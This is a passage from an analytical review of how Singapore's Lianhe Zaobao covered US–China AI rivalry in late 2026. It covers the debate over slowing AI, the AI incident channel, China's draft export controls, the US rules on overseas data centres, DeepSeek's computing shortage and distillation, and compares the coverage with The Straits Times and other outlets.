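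Lin Ching-fu, who heads the institute of technology law at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, told Zaobao that different political systems translate the same uncertainty into different policy language. But he said that both countries assume AI should develop quickly, and that their rivalry leaves each with fewer policy options.

His second point is hard to reconcile with the page's summary line, a description in the code that search engines can display under the headline. The line reads 美国倾向放缓发展, "the United States leans towards slowing development". The article attributes this view only to some technology leaders, and Trump had rejected the idea a week before. Someone who read only the search result would get the American government's position backwards, and might conclude that Washington had offered a slowdown and China had refused. Neither government wanted to slow down, so their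 positions were closer to each other than either was to Amodei's.

On 27 September the New York Times also reported that China sees AI as a technology like any other, to be used for national development through careful planning. The article, which Taiwan's Central News Agency relayed the next day, added that China regards the warnings as a pretext for containing it, and that many Chinese people find it almost unthinkable that the Communist Party could lose control of a technology. Afra Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, asked how anyone could persuade a party with such power over society to fear a program running on a computer. Wang's explanation, which is about political power, is compatible with Li's, which is about economics and engineering.

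### A staff column and the outside commentaries

Huang Weiman (黄伟曼), a Zaobao staff columnist, focused more on the companies than on the two countries. In her 18 September column, she played on a Chinese idiom about raising a tiger that later turns on its owner, and asked who the tiger was. She wrote that people should listen when technology bosses warn that AI may be dangerous, but questioned whether only those who built it first should have the power to decide its future. She noted that the people best able to drive the race had become the leading voices on whether to slow it. She mentioned that some commentators in China called the dispute a "new AI Cold War", but did not adopt the phrase herself.

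Most outside contributors wrote about rivalry between states. Xu Yaonan (许耀楠) blamed Trump in a Lianhe Zaobao commentary on 27 September. The headline refers to the president's "new hegemonism" (新霸权主义), a word Beijing often uses about the United States. According to Xu, Trump reasons that the United States could lose its dominant position in the world for decades if it slowed down while China accelerated.

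Yang Song (杨颂) and Zhang Huyue (张湖月), writing in Lianhe Zaobao on 7 October, looked for something the two governments might agree on. Better AI makes it easier to find and exploit flaws in software, and attackers have the advantage over defenders, so even the country with the best models remains vulnerable. This gives both sides a reason to refrain from AI-assisted attacks on banks, power grids and communications. But when damage occurs, neither may be able to tell whether the other caused it on purpose. The writers cited the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Recorded attacks traced to groups in China fell sharply afterwards, but Yang and Zhang acknowledged that the fall had begun before the agreement.

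In Lianhe Zaobao on 18 October, Harold James accused the United States and China of a "Stalinist" moral calculation, in which a technology's eventual rewards justify almost any risk taken to reach them. He named Xi as well as Trump among those who confuse AI's real benefits with a promise of near-absolute power. The page carries the tag that seems to mark articles for Zaobao's China-facing site, which suggests that its editors do not avoid everything likely to offend Beijing.

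Xiao Hongde (肖宏德) took no side on slowing AI down in a Lianhe Zaobao commentary on 12 October. Xiao argued that the countries will compete over how well their governments use AI to predict problems and correct mistakes, which depends on organisation as much as technology.

James is a historian at Princeton University, Zhang a law professor at the University of Southern California, and Yang a professor at London Business School. The free parts of their articles, and of Xu's and Xiao's, give no affiliation, though subscribers may find one at the end. In 2023, Lee Hsien Loong advised the paper to make clear whom foreign contributors speak for. A line under the author's name, above the paywall, would do this for every reader. The line would matter most for Xu and Xiao, who are harder to identify than a well-known historian like James.

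### Singapore's position

The Singapore government also thought a slowdown was unrealistic, but it wanted binding international rules more than either China or the United States did. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, told the United Nations General Assembly on 26 September that competition between major powers and commercial interests had made it impractical to stop AI's advance. Like Li, he compared AI to a fast car that needs good brakes, but he said it also needs traffic rules that mean the same thing in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore. Lianhe Zaobao reported the speech in detail.

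Balakrishnan suggested considering a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the one for climate change. He said any new international body should set technical standards and verify compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. He wanted all countries to take part, which resembles China's call for multilateralism, but his emphasis on verification is closer to Amodei's position. Verification would require the US and China to let outsiders check their systems, which is a greater commitment than general statements about cooperation.

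A day earlier he had discussed China's motives with Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society. Balakrishnan said China had missed the industrial revolution and suffered a long decline and unequal treaties. Now, he said, it perhaps believed that its moment had come and would not want anyone to stand in its way. His explanation of China's reluctance to slow down was sympathetic, but he offered it as a guess and did not endorse the conclusion.

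US and Chinese officials again set out their differences in Singapore on 13 October, at the opening of the city's annual cyber week. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said that slow, bureaucratic international institutions could not handle the new threats and that trusted partners should act together instead. He warned that technology that looks cheap may create security risks. Wang Yingkang, an official of China's central cyberspace office, called for a fair global system of AI governance and offered to share warnings with other countries about dangerous AI agents.

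Lianhe Zaobao gave both men space and quoted Cairncross's criticism directly. Its headline grouped the United Nations, represented by its technology envoy Amandeep Gill, with China as supporters of global coordination. Both did support it, but "global coordination" can mean very different things. Wang's office is also the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates chatbots and censors the internet. Zaobao gave his full title but did not explain the connection.

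### The September summit

By then the two presidents had agreed on something more modest. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Chen reported the next day that China had not yet accepted, and that the talks excluded controls on advanced chips.

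Trump and Xi approved a communication channel for AI incidents at their Washington summit on 24 September. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, according to CCTV. The governments had held one such meeting in Geneva in May 2024. CCTV called the channel an important breakthrough and compared it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Rudd told CCTV he understood that the channel was already working.

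Such a channel could help with the problem Yang and Zhang described by letting one government ask the other whether an attack was deliberate. It works only if each side believes the other's answers, and it does not oblige either to slow down, admit inspectors or test its models. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

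## Export controls and scarce computing power, October to December 2026

Three weeks after the Washington summit, China proposed export controls on its own AI. On 21 July, Lianhe Zaobao had already relayed a Financial Times report that China's commerce ministry was asking AI and chip companies how to keep advanced Chinese technology from the West. The ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on sending training data abroad and on letting foreign users download models. Zaobao also cited an earlier Reuters report of a meeting about restricting China's most advanced models, including some that companies had not yet released. It added that China, like the United States, now treated advanced AI as a key national asset that needed controls.

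On open-weight models, the proposal of 16 October was milder than those reports had suggested. The commerce ministry (商务部) and the science ministry published a list of 40 technologies to add to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, and invited comments until 15 November. Of these, 23 concern AI: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power. A ministry spokesperson explained the details to the state news agency Xinhua:

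| Technology or activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Export banned |
| AI that helps find flaws in software | Export restricted |
| Installing a restricted model abroad | Counts as a technology export |
| Installing it on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Releasing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence or similar easing |
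| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Exempt |
| Foreign customers' use of a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface | Exempt |

Most foreign users of DeepSeek would therefore notice no change. Those who have already downloaded a model can keep it, and the controls do not cover those who use the app or connect their software to DeepSeek's servers. Access to future open-weight models is uncertain, because they still require a licence, and a government that grants it automatically today can start refusing it later.

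### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), published on 24 October, covered an announcement made the day before by Yuyuan Tantian, an online outlet run by the state broadcaster CCTV. According to the outlet, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading Chinese developer, had completed the registration needed to release their models openly and license them abroad.

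Zaobao attributed the news to "Chinese official media" at the start of its headline. The article also cited a Reuters report in which MiniMax confirmed that it had registered "some" of its recent and forthcoming models. For DeepSeek, its only source was the CCTV outlet.

Zaobao did not question other official claims. It repeated Yuyuan Tantian's statements that internet users abroad were calling on other Chinese developers to follow, and that a clear, predictable procedure would strengthen foreign users' confidence, but it quoted no foreign user, developer or trade lawyer. It also did not mention that registration had been compulsory since 16 October for anyone exporting a listed technology. Exporters must give the ministry the recipient's details, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. Two companies had filed a form that the law now required, which is little evidence of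 how officials will treat licence applications once the final list takes effect.

The background paragraphs were more independent. The ministry's spokesperson had called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Zaobao instead described it as Beijing's latest move, amid rivalry with the United States, to restrict the transfer of tools it considers vital to national security. The paper then reported the ministry's assurance that most AI technology would remain exportable.

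The Straits Times, which has the same publisher, ran a more sceptical account in English a day before Zaobao's article. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was not cutting off the supply of open models but was "making clear that it can". She thought the stakes were even higher for the start-ups and research institutions abroad that had come to depend on these models than for the Chinese industry. Zaobao's article was a short news report rather than an opinion piece like hers, but one sentence on what Beijing could do with its new power would have made it much more useful to a Singapore company building on DeepSeek.

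### The American rules on overseas data centres

On 16 November, the day after China's comment period closed, new American rules took effect. They are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting time on advanced Nvidia chips in other countries, as Amodei had urged in September. Earlier controls had mostly governed where chips could go, so Chinese companies could still rent them abroad.

The rules have two main parts. The first, which applies worldwide, requires a US licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. The South Korean news site iNews24 reported that this includes computing power a Chinese company obtains through an intermediary, but that there is a conditional exception for systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and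 social media. The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because Washington sees a high risk that the technology will reach restricted countries from there. American companies in those five countries are exempt if they meet reporting conditions.

The threshold in the first part is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s, which have the same score as the H100, so the threshold is a little over a third of that number. Linked data centres count as one, according to an article on the business site Huxiu, so a Chinese customer cannot stay below the threshold by spreading its work across connected buildings.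 Officials will consider applications case by case, and there is a 90-day transition period.

The rules are therefore strict but not a complete ban, and Zaobao reported this correctly. On 19 November, its Chongqing correspondent, Liu Liu, wrote that overseas data centres supplying Chinese companies with "large amounts" of computing power would need export licences. The Straits Times was less careful. Its photo caption on 7 December said the rules prevented overseas data centres from serving companies based in China, and mentioned neither the threshold nor the licences.

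Liu's account of the politics is weaker. She wrote that US controls had intensified after revelations about the private life of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, who had long opposed chip restrictions, but this sequence does not show that one caused the other. The way the rules were drafted is more relevant. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never before seen a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office, "that was not written by BIS". This suggests the initiative came from elsewhere in the government.

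### Singapore's interests and Beijing's reply

Lianhe Zaobao covered the rules as a Singapore business story as much as a Chinese one. Data-centre and cloud companies told the paper that they would study the details and watch developments. The next day, the paper published an explainer on how a company can train AI without buying chips. The explainer's search-engine summary warned that Singapore's industry faced a test of compliance and reputation. Lianhe Zaobao also reported that Singapore and the United States had agreed to discuss how Singapore users could keep getting American technology through trusted channels.

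Huang Shaowei's DeepSeek feature had left out the suspected diversion of chips through Singapore, but the paper now reported repeatedly that Washington considered Singapore a risk. The later articles were also more specific about who would lose. Analysts interviewed by the paper expected pressure on non-American suppliers of computing power and on hardware and construction businesses, while the big American cloud companies might gain. One article relayed a warning from the ratings company S&P Global that Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, might be the most exposed. The article's summary mistakenly referred to "five Southeast Asian countries", although one of the five is Brazil.

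Zaobao's tone was calmer than that of its English-language sister paper, The Straits Times. Garekar (2026) wrote in the first sentence of *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown "could snuff out the region's data centre boom". Zaobao reported in its headline the same day that operators were paying close attention. The companies had only just seen the rules, so Zaobao's caution was reasonable, though readers had to wait over a week for the estimates from S&P and the analysts.

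Beijing replied on 17 November. The foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun called the rules economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning applying American law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo also accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported.

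Zaobao's headline on the reply reported only that Beijing "criticises" (批) long-arm jurisdiction for disrupting global supply chains. Its coverage of the rules was also fuller than Xinhua's English report, which mentioned the licences for the five countries but did not explain that Chinese companies had been renting computing power abroad. Without that fact, it is hard to see why Washington acted. A month before Guo's complaint about national security, the commerce ministry had itself justified China's own draft partly by the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure and defence systems.

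### Has Chinese AI reached its "darkest hour"?

On the day of Beijing's reply, Lianhe Zaobao's afternoon column, under the byline 察客, discussed a problem that ordinary Chinese users could see for themselves. DeepSeek was now rationing its service, citing "insufficient computing power". The column's headline asked whether Chinese AI was going through its "darkest hour" (至暗时刻).

Most of the evidence in its free opening comes from Chinese users and social media:

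| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek no longer supports long conversations after more than seven days without activity | Unnamed users |
| It has shortened the text that users can enter at one time | Unnamed users |
| "DeepSeek usage limit reached" was a trending topic on 16 November | Weibo, a Chinese social media platform |
| Users asked the founder, Liang Wenfeng, to charge them money | Comments on DeepSeek's official social media account |
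| The industry is in its "darkest hour" | Independent Chinese online commentators (自媒体) |

These sources are good evidence of the public mood. One user asked how long DeepSeek could survive without making money, and how it could compete with American models that way. Customers rarely ask to be charged, and the comments show that some users saw the company's survival as a matter of national competition. The sources are weaker evidence of DeepSeek's finances or how many chips it has, and the columnist was careful to attribute "darkest hour" to the online commentators and to add a question mark.

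The column questioned whether Chinese AI companies can get enough computing power and whether they can keep offering free services. DeepSeek had already had overloaded servers and interruptions during the year, but this time it directly blamed a lack of computing power. A photo caption added that Chinese companies were struggling to earn money from AI and that anxiety was spreading through the industry.

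The caption listed the new American rules first among the causes of that anxiety. The rules may well have added to it, but they cannot have caused the shortage, because users had noticed the limits before the rules took effect and the 90-day transition had barely begun. Older chip controls and heavy demand for a free service are more plausible causes. DeepSeek's plan for its own chip would not ease the shortage quickly.

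The column has the tags that seem to mark articles for both of Zaobao's websites. If so, the editors were willing to show readers in China a discouraging picture of a company that many Chinese people regard as a national success.

### Distillation and the users of Chinese models

Chinese developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. On 17 November Lianhe Zaobao reported on a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that the practice had spread from research to wide use in industry, and that some companies had developed software to automate it.

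The article credits Reuters for the investigation and contains no interviews by Zaobao. It explains that distillation is not in itself illegal, that developers around the world use it, and that it cannot copy all of a stronger model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. In the main dispute it covers, an American official told Reuters that Washington considered large-scale distillation the main reason China was closing the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

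The documents are strong evidence that Chinese researchers distil American models, since the researchers describe it in published papers, but they do not show how much of China's progress comes from it. The examples in Zaobao's version date from November 2024 to February 2026 and involve OpenAI models that were far from the best by the time the article appeared. Zaobao linked to other articles with more recent examples, including an October report, credited to American media, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used GPT-6 Astra to train new models. It also linked to the Chinese commerce ministry's defence of distillation as common practice.

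According to the same investigation, US officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was willing to act where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no specific promise. Chinese developers had since asked their own regulators how to distinguish normal use of a foreign model from organised harvesting. Zaobao kept this detail, which complicates the official Chinese position, since the companies would hardly need such guidance if every form of distillation were plainly acceptable.

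The United States was also considering how to discourage its own companies from using Chinese models. On 19 November, Liu relayed a Reuters report that the Treasury and the White House's science office had discussed making American companies disclose such use. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen, might be among them. The proposal would embarrass companies that use Chinese models without forbidding them to do so. Zaobao noted that it was unclear whether the proposal had enough support within the government.

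Exporters already have to state on China's registration form who will receive their technology. An American disclosure rule would require some of the same customers to report what they had received.

Liu added interviews with scholars to the Reuters material. They expected tighter American policy, but thought that China had become noticeably better able to retaliate and that the two sides would have more room to bargain. The first paragraphs attribute this opinion to the scholars, but the headline states as fact that China's ability to hit back has grown. Zaobao was more careful with "darkest hour", and this headline favours Beijing. China's proposed controls and its threat of countermeasures make the opinion plausible, but neither had yet shown that retaliation could change American policy.

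Liu also reported that Trump, who was visiting Shenzhen, told Fox News on 19 November that the United States might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced. This possible compromise would give China the chips only after American companies had moved on to better ones, which would preserve much of the gap.

### A forecast that the American lead will grow

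On 7 December, Lianhe Zaobao relayed a forecast that American AI developers would extend their lead over China in 2027, partly because of the restrictions on renting Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia. The article credits a Bloomberg report on work by a team led by the analyst Robert Lea at Bloomberg Intelligence, the company's research arm. Two months earlier, the newspaper had relayed research that put the American lead at a record low.

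Lea's team based the forecast on finances as well as chips. American companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on Nvidia's best hardware, which lets them train new models faster and serve more users. China's market of businesses that pay for AI is less mature, and its AI companies are fighting a price war. The analysts did not expect the Chinese industry to have positive cash flow before 2030, and thought it might become more dependent on government support. Specialist developers looked more vulnerable than the large technology groups to the rising cost of renting computing power, which could delay DeepSeek's and Moonshot's plans to go public.

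The companies' statements give the forecast some support. Tencent had said in November that its model training would slow. Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business over the next few quarters, until its own chips could make up for the shortage. ByteDance was planning a 300-megawatt data centre in Brazil, its largest outside China, but its loans for the project were delayed. The forecast is weakest on timing, because it covers a year in which Washington may grant some licences, Chinese chip production may grow faster than expected, and developers will keep finding ways to get more from limited computing power, as DeepSeek did with R1.

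Zaobao added no interviews and was inconsistent about how certain the analysts were. The article's first sentence says the American lead "will" (将) grow, while its headline and a later paragraph say the new restrictions "may" (或, 可能) widen the gap. The headline also says "further widen", which is confusing because the article describes a gap that had been shrinking until September. Still, the paper relayed Bloomberg's research both when it was favourable to Chinese AI and when it was not. In August its own journalist had written about American panic over China's progress, and by December the paper was giving similar prominence to the obstacles.

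### The same shortage in The Straits Times

Also on 7 December, Lim Min Zhang's *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (2026) discussed the shortage in The Straits Times. Like Zaobao's afternoon columnist three weeks earlier, Lim began with DeepSeek's limits, which he described as restrictions on non-paying users, meant to save scarce computing power. He mentioned daily caps as well as the shorter limit on text.

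Lim and Zaobao used similar material, but Lim summarised "reports" that had "surfaced in China" and users' complaints, while Zaobao named Weibo, gave the date the topic trended and quoted the comments. Zaobao's readers could therefore better judge where the story came from. Lim also wrote that DeepSeek had cut off long-running conversations, whereas Zaobao specified those that had been inactive for more than seven days, a much smaller inconvenience for someone in the middle of a task.

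Zaobao's opening was mainly about DeepSeek and its users, who worried that the company could not last without income from them. Lim's headline was about a struggle between states over access to computing power. The line beneath it was a firm verdict that American curbs "mark a long road ahead for Chinese AI development", whereas Zaobao had only asked whether things were as dark as some Chinese commentators thought. Lim had the advantage of writing later, after Tencent and Alibaba had acknowledged the curbs' effects.

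Zaobao carried an equally gloomy assessment from Bloomberg's analysts that day. The Straits Times published the judgement as its own columnist's view, while Zaobao attributed the bleakest conclusions to Chinese internet users and foreign researchers.
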